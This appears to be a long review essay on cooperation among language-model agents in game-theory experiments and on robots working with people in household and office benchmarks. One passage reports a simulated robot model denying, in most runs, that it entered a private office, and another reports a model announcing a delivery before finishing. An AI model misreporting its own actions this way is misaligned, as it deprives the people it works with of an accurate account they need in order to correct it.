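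A very cautious player might pay the fair share even when the risk is small. But every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also paid when there was no risk, which caution can't explain.

The models did respond to other players, though often badly. Huynh and colleagues paired each model with five scripted partners. For every model except Grok, the partners' behavior explained most of the variation in how much it contributed, and the level of risk explained at most 5%. When the partners contributed nothing, the target was out of reach, yet Qwen contributed about 30 of its 40 units, more than it did with generous partners. Some early contributions make sense while a player is learning what the others will do, but Qwen contributed 12 of those units after the target had become impossible to reach.

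Qwen also typically paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Six players who pay 2 units every round reach the target of 120 exactly, so one missed payment makes the group fall short. Groups of six Gemini players always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Claude players paid slightly more than necessary, so a group of them could absorb the shortfall.

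### Long memories

Reciprocity requires some memory of what the partner did, but more memory isn't always better. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. They told the models that another round was 99% likely and instructed them to aim for long-term reward. They varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80.

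With no memory of earlier rounds, the models mostly defected. Remembering two rounds usually raised cooperation sharply. Longer memories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and in the other 10 it stayed at 95% or more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it saw two rounds and 21% when it saw 80. *CoopEval* showed its models only three rounds, so it may have tested repetition at close to the memory length that best supports cooperation.

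The likely cause is that one defection leads to retaliation, and both stay in the record for many rounds, where they seem to justify more defection. To check whether the length of the text was the cause instead, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented records of cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested.

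Models often cooperated less when they reasoned before answering. In one game with 80 rounds of memory, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time when it answered immediately and 7% of the time when it reasoned first. This is the most extreme case, because the researchers picked the game that was hardest for each model.

Liu and colleagues also trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about future benefits in the common-pot game. With 80 rounds of memory, its cooperation in that game rose from 50% to 100%, and in the trust game, which it hadn't trained on, from 35% to 100%. They think it learned to look ahead. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so it may just have learned to cooperate. Testing it against a partner that always defects would help show which it learned.

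### Hundreds of agents

Retaliation is much harder in a large group. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which AI companies' web crawlers, competing to download training data, took down some small code-hosting sites. Each crawler gained by downloading quickly, but together they overloaded the sites they depended on.

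To test large groups with less computation, the researchers had three models write strategies in words and then turn them into programs. Half of the strategies came from prompts asking for a "Collective" attitude, which puts the group first, and half from prompts asking for a "Selfish" one. Groups of 4 to 256 programs then played three games for 20 rounds each. Groups did worse as the share of selfish programs rose, and the decline was often steeper in larger groups. Results also depended on which model wrote the strategies. In a game about sharing a renewable resource, a group of 64 programs did only half as well as possible when all of them came from Gemini's "Collective" prompts.

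The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. The table gives the total payoff after 2,000 rounds of copying, on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%):

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common pot | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Sharing a renewable resource | 91% | 15% |

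The rules of the common-pot game partly explain the collapse. Each contribution is doubled and divided equally among the $n$ players in a group, so a player who pays in 1 unit gets back $2/n$ units from it. That is half a unit in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so cooperating costs the individual nearly twice as much in the larger group. When groups are small, some also consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and their members earn enough that others copy them.

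The programs were also told only how many players had cooperated in the previous round, not which ones, so they couldn't single out a defector or build a reputation. They couldn't sign contracts either. The results are a reason to worry about anonymous crowds of agents, but they are less relevant to agents with known identities and enforceable agreements.

Larger groups can make cooperation harder, but Huynh and colleagues found that a larger population can favor it. They kept the groups at six players and changed only the number of agents that could copy one another. With six agents in all, the model that contributed least became more common, because it always beat the others in its group. With 30 agents, Gemini's strategy of contributing its fair share spread at moderate and high risk, because groups that kept missing the target did worse than other groups.

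### Why studies disagree

Some researchers report that language models always defect, and others that they nearly always cooperate. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers told the models and whether the models would meet the same partner again.

GPT-5.2 almost always defected when it played only once and was told to maximize its points. It cooperated 54% of the time in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), where it could respond to what its partner did. Together, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3 cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% of the time with exploitative ones. They also cooperated more with partners that had a good reputation (62%) than with those with a bad one (42%).

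How much AI agents cooperate can depend heavily on the attitude they are assigned. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares strategies that the same models produced when assigned different attitudes. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies cooperated with one another less than 1% of the time, and its cooperative ones did so 100% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was harder to make hostile, and its aggressive strategies cooperated 41% of the time.

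Stating a goal can matter as much. Huynh and colleagues' original prompt gave the models no goal. A new, more neutrally worded version told them that only their own final cash mattered. With that prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5's payments at zero risk fell from 20.9 units to 0.3, and Gemini's fell from 20 to 1.4. GPT-5.6 Luna paid about 8 units at a 10% risk and 20 at 90%, and was the only model whose payments varied with risk in line with the arithmetic.

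Even minor changes in wording can change a model's choice. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, asked seven models how much to take from a shared resource or pay toward a common good, with a suggested number already filled in. The same model could follow the suggestion closely under one phrasing and ignore it under another. Inviting the model to "select whatever number you prefer" weakened the effect of the suggestion.

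Information about the partner can also reverse a model's choice. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found that eight of nine models defected essentially every time in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. When given a score for how similarly their partner makes decisions, six of the eight always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, switching fully somewhere between 60% and 80%.

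Cooperating with a similar partner can make sense. Suppose your partner makes the same choice as you with probability $q$ and otherwise defects. With the payoffs in the first table, cooperating earns $2q$ and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when $q$ is above one half. If the partner otherwise does the opposite of what you do, the threshold is three quarters. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since your choice doesn't cause your partner's. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity. Gemini and Claude also responded to similarity scores that were random noise, so a dishonest partner might be able to win their cooperation with a made-up score.

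Models differ in how much they cooperate even when they get the same prompt. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on the same games. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37% for people who play once. It also changed between generations, falling from 50% to 1.5% across OpenAI's smallest models and rising from 8% to 57% across Google's Flash models. A company that upgrades its agents could therefore make them much less cooperative in negotiations without noticing.

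Older studies add to the confusion because the models they tested behaved differently. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models cooperated more when a game was about friends sharing something than when the same game had most other settings. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) reports that three early models rarely defected first.

### Does a habit of cooperating count as social intelligence?

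A fixed habit of cooperating can be useful because others can plan around someone who predictably does their share. People split bills and queue, for example, without calculating what they gain. Gemini's rule of paying 2 units a round was its groups' best option whenever the risk was above one half.

But a model that cooperates out of habit can do badly when circumstances change. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) disguised the game as a choice between blue and yellow and gave it to small open models, most of them old. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in all 100 rounds, both with a fixed partner and when told in the prompt that its opponent would keep changing. People in an earlier experiment cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 29% with changing ones. Qwen earned more than they did, but only because its partner also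 always cooperated. It would have earned nothing against a partner that always defected.

Affonso's final-round results show why cooperation is hard to interpret. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth of ten rounds, then defected every time in the last, when nobody could punish it. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Gemini showed more strategic understanding, but most people would prefer Claude as a business partner. Cooperation depends partly on what an agent values, and a socially intelligent agent isn't necessarily trustworthy.

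I would count cooperation as evidence of social intelligence only when it changes sensibly with the partner and the stakes. The frontier models that cooperated with generous partners and resisted exploitative ones meet that standard in two-player games. The cheaper models in the disaster game mostly don't. When researchers asked whether paying would earn more than not paying at a given risk, three of them usually answered correctly, but they kept paying the same amount when the risk changed. Similarly, models that play Overcooked sometimes identify a partner's task correctly and then act as if they hadn't.

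### Have the models read the answers?

The Prisoner's Dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a model may recognize the game and recall that rational players defect. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues that language models generally handle well-known games this way. Tewolde and colleagues found that the models they tested did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and they suspect that its prominence in training data may be one reason.

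*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested how a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, plays games when their names are removed. The model did well on famous games, but with anonymous tables of random payoffs it found a good strategy in only 34% of games with two options per player and 2% of games with five. These were games of pure conflict rather than social dilemmas. A small model's arithmetic is also a poor guide to frontier models that can do research-level mathematics.

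Recall of training material can explain why models defect in a single game much better than it explains the rest of the evidence. In *CoopEval*, models had to write workable contracts and mediator plans, and as far as its researchers know, nobody had tested language models with mediators before. But the theory behind contracts and mediators was already published, so the models could draw on it.

A stronger version of the objection is that a familiar game also shows the model what kind of answer the researchers are looking for. An agent that shares a rate-limited online service with thousands of others gets no payoff table and may not notice that it is in a dilemma. The crawlers that overloaded code-hosting sites were in that position, and a model's score on the Prisoner's Dilemma is weak evidence of whether it would have slowed down in their place.

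## Can robots work alongside people and other robots?

A person and a household robot usually want the same outcome, but the robot has to see, move and grasp while it keeps track of its partner. In one simple task from PARTNR, Meta's benchmark of household tasks shared by a simulated person and a robot, the pair have to bring two cups to the kitchen, fill them and take them to the dining table. Only the person can fill cups, and the same two cups must be used at every stage.

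| Step | What a good robot does | Ability it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the work | Fetches cups and leaves the filling to the person | Knowing what each partner can do |
| Fetching | Searches the house, picks up a cup and carries it | Perception and movement |
| Noticing progress | Sees that the person already has one cup and brings only one more | Tracking the partner and the task |
| Waiting | Leaves a cup on the counter until it is full | Judging when the partner has finished |
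| Asking | Checks which cups to use if it finds five | Recognizing its own uncertainty, and communicating |
| Repairing a mistake | Brings back a cup that it took to the table empty | Detecting an error and changing the plan |

### People and language models on PARTNR

The *PARTNR* benchmark (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) has 100,000 tasks set in 60 simulated houses. People completed 93% of the tasks they tried. When a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, controlled both the robot and the simulated person, the pair completed 30%.

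Most of that gap came from problems with perception and movement rather than teamwork. When the simulator gave the agents accurate information about objects and carried out their movements for them, the pair completed 73% of tasks, the same as one agent working alone. Learned movements cut this to 57%, and having to rely on their own cameras cut it further to 30%. However, two agents took 31% more steps than one, partly because they repeated each other's work.

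The researchers also had 129 people do the tasks by controlling a figure in the simulator, alone or with a partner:

| Team | Tasks completed | Simulator steps | Robot's share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 93% | 3,047 | none |
| Two people, one controlling the robot | 93% | 2,370 | 59% |
| A person and a robot run by Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 4,268 | 16% |
| A person and a robot run by a smaller, fine-tuned model | 92% | 3,443 | 26% |

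Working with a second person saved 22% of the time a person needed alone. Working with a robot run by a language model made the person slower than working alone, by 40% with the large model and 13% with the small one. In simulation, the small model planned about as well as the large one but responded 8.6 times faster, which probably explains much of its advantage as a partner.

In July 2025, Li, Hamilton and colleagues reran PARTNR with newer models in *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models*. In the hardest set-up, where each agent plans separately and has to search for objects, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 77%. The paper describes this as the share of decisions that succeeded, but it is probably the share of tasks. If each task scores 0 or 1 and the average is 0.77, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.77 \times 0.23} \approx 0.42$, which is close to the 0.4 the paper gives.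 The comparable score from 2024 is therefore 73%. The newer model also took about 50% more steps than the 2024 one.

*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, October 2026) reported scores of 83.6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 81.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on 1,000 tasks. Llama 3.1 70B reached at most 77.5%, which implies a gain of about six points in two years. Neither of the newer models is among the strongest of 2026.

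Both reruns gave the agents accurate information about objects and carried out their movements for them, so neither repeated the set-up that produced the 30%. GPT-6 Astra's progress with robot arms suggests that it would do much better in that set-up, though its slow responses would be a difficulty.

### Watching a partner and predicting it

Szlatincsán and colleagues studied what helps two agents work together. Some agents received a short description of their partner's current action, such as "Picking apple", whenever the two were in the same room. These descriptions cut wasted work from 38% to 28% of actions for DeepSeek and from 44% to 33% for Gemini. Agents that shared their knowledge of object locations finished up to 25% sooner but did not complete more tasks.

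The researchers also told some agents to predict their partner's next action before choosing their own. This lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, and DeepSeek's fell from 82% to 75% when it had no other information about its partner. This is probably because an agent that expects its partner to fetch the second cup may treat that job as done, so nobody fetches it. Similarly, an agent in Overcooked did better when a small program interrupted its plan after the partner did something unexpected. In both cases, reacting to what the partner had done was more useful than relying on a prediction.

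The robot also tended to finish before the simulated person. It did 52% to 61% of the subtasks in every run, but only the person could clean, fill or switch things on. Those jobs often come last, which can leave the person to finish alone.

Working out what a partner has already done is harder when a robot can't get that information from a simulator. *STEP* (2026) had GPT-4o infer it for recorded assembly jobs, so that a robot could take over partway through. GPT-4o's error score for the current state of the assembly roughly doubled, from 2.5 when the person had done 30% of the work to 4.9 at 90%. GPT-4o is an old model, but the trend makes sense because a longer history gives a model more chances to make mistakes.

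PARTNR's agents can't talk to each other, although *LLawCo* (2026) introduces a version in which they can. Robots that can talk may still be unable to use what they hear. *Safe and Interpretable Multimodal Path Planning for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) tested this in 20 simulated household scenarios. A simulated person gave the robot an instruction as the two approached each other, and the robot had to follow it without a collision. A path planner alone succeeded 8.3% of the time, and vision-language models alone failed every task that involved several rooms. The study's system, using Gemini 3.0 Pro, reached 80%.

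### Butter-Bench

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from Andon Labs, used a real robot to test noticing and waiting. Six language models each controlled a small armless robot with a tray, built on a wheeled base from the Roomba maker iRobot. Its main job was to deliver butter in an office. The models received photos and a map, and could drive the robot, wait and send messages. Each model had five attempts at each of six tasks. Three people did the same tasks remotely with the same tools, without knowing the layout in advance.

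| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Work out which one holds the butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the person has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the person takes the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
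| **Average** | **40%** | **37%** | **30%** | **95%** |

The robot had to notice that the person wasn't at the place marked on its map, then ask where they were or keep looking. None of the six models did this in their 30 combined attempts. Grok 4 failed the waiting task by announcing that the butter had arrived and returning to its charger six seconds later.

The instructions may have made the models look worse by describing the office as very busy and telling the robot to ask questions only when it needed to. One of the three people also failed the waiting task.

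No newer run seems to exist, so the best score of 40% is over a year old. The models' route planning has probably improved since then, as their floor plans have. It is harder to guess whether their social judgment has improved. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically for robots, averaged only 27%, so that training didn't help.

Waiting was still a problem in *PAIR* (November 2026), a benchmark of household robots in smart homes. A planning model gave instructions to a vision-language-action model (VLA), which moved the robot. The planner could wait or let the current instruction continue, but it never did. Over 80% of the time that it replaced an instruction, it did so after just five seconds, often before the robot had finished. The planner did not improve the robot's overall performance. It helped only when it could operate appliances directly through their software, which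 raised success on those steps from 0.4% to about 14%.

A robot also has to be honest about its mistakes, because a person can't help put them right if the robot gives a false account of them. In one of the simulations that Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed to provoke failures, Claude Fable 5.1 denied in 62 of 100 runs that it had entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

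### Handing things to a person

Some of the best evidence from real people comes from Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Assist*. They trained a VLA, π0.5, to help a person assemble a radio. The arm passed over parts and tools without being asked, using only its cameras to judge when the person was ready.

The robot tended to hand things over too early because of how VLAs learn. The VLA learns to predict 16 actions at once, which cover 1.6 seconds of a recording. Suppose a recording shows the robot holding a screwdriver while the person's hands are on the table, and the person reaches out a second later. The actions the VLA learns to predict while the hands are still on the table already include the start of the handover, so the model sometimes learns to move before anybody reaches out.

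The problem shrinks if the robot acts on fewer predictions before looking again, but its movement becomes less smooth. Xu and colleagues instead had the model generate several possible movements and favor those that stayed near places where the robot had waited in the recordings. In a test with a motionless partner, the robot started about seven unwanted handovers in five minutes without this method and none with it, though they ran each version only twice. The method also raised the robot's average reaction time from 0.29 to 0.40 seconds.

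Sixteen people then built the radio with two versions of the robot. One executed four actions before looking again, and the other used the new method to execute 12. Everyone finished with both versions, but the 12-action one was faster and needed fewer resets, and 11 people preferred it. However, it fumbled more grasps and bumped people's hands about eight times across the 16 sessions, compared with once for the four-action version. A reaction time of under half a second is fast enough for passing a tool, but not always for avoiding a moving hand.

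The study didn't compare the robot with a human helper or with no helper, so we can't tell whether the robot saved time. PARTNR made that comparison with real people, and its robots slowed them down.

### Robots working with other robots

A team of robots can avoid much of the coordination problem if one model plans for all of them. In PARTNR, a single planner controlling both agents needed 30% fewer steps than two separate planners and completed about as many tasks. This isn't possible when one partner is a person, or when the robots come from companies that don't share a planner. Those robots would face zero-shot coordination when they first worked together.

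When Google launched Gemini Robotics ER 2 in July 2026, it demonstrated the humanoid Apollo 2 working with a two-armed robot, the Franka F3 Duo. Google says the robots communicate through a "shared semantic understanding" and pass work to each other. Presumably they exchange descriptions of objects and goals that both can use despite having different bodies. In the announcement, Google doesn't describe the messages or say whether one copy of the model directs both robots.

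Google published no success rate for the teamwork, but it did measure skills that a handoff depends on. ER 2 identified when key events happened in a video, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy. It was much worse at judging how far a task had progressed. In a handoff, the second robot could start too early if a half-finished job were mistaken for a finished one.

ER 2 can also stop a humanoid when a person comes near and resume once the area is clear. Parada describes a new test, ASIMOV-Agentic, that measures whether a model asks a person for help when it is uncertain. The models tested in Butter-Bench were poor at asking for help, so results on this test would be informative.

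### Simulated partners and slow replies

A simulated partner can make a robot look less successful and more helpful than it would be in a real home. On PARTNR, teams with a real person completed over 90% of tasks, because people worked around the robot's mistakes and the simulated person couldn't. But the robot did about 60% of the work with a simulated partner and only 16% to 26% with a real one.

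People sometimes play the robots in these studies. In *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026), groups of four cleaned a virtual apartment, with some members playing robots. The cleaning robot needed help when chairs blocked its way. The study explores how people would like to talk to robots, but a person playing a robot understands far more than a real robot does.

Studies with real robots are usually small and short. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of studies that use language models, describes laboratory experiments as still central to the field. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) examined how people respond to a robot's repeated failures, but none of its 54 participants had worked with a robot before. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) tested a physically assistive robot with 18 people aged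 74 to 90, who are closer to the likely users, but each had only one session.

People's first interactions with a robot may not predict how they would work with it every day. In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), where a commercial language model generated the robot's behavior, some participants said they would make more indirect requests if they had longer to get to know the robot. Familiarity could therefore make the robot's task more difficult, because an indirect request such as "It's getting dark in here" is harder to interpret than "turn on the lamp".

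Slow decisions may limit joint work even when the decisions are good. Someone holding out a hand for a screwdriver probably won't wait the ten seconds or so that GPT-6.2 Astra takes per decision. Google designed ER 2 to avoid "stop-and-think" pauses by planning while the robot is moving, but that doesn't help if the person has changed their mind by the time the plan is ready.
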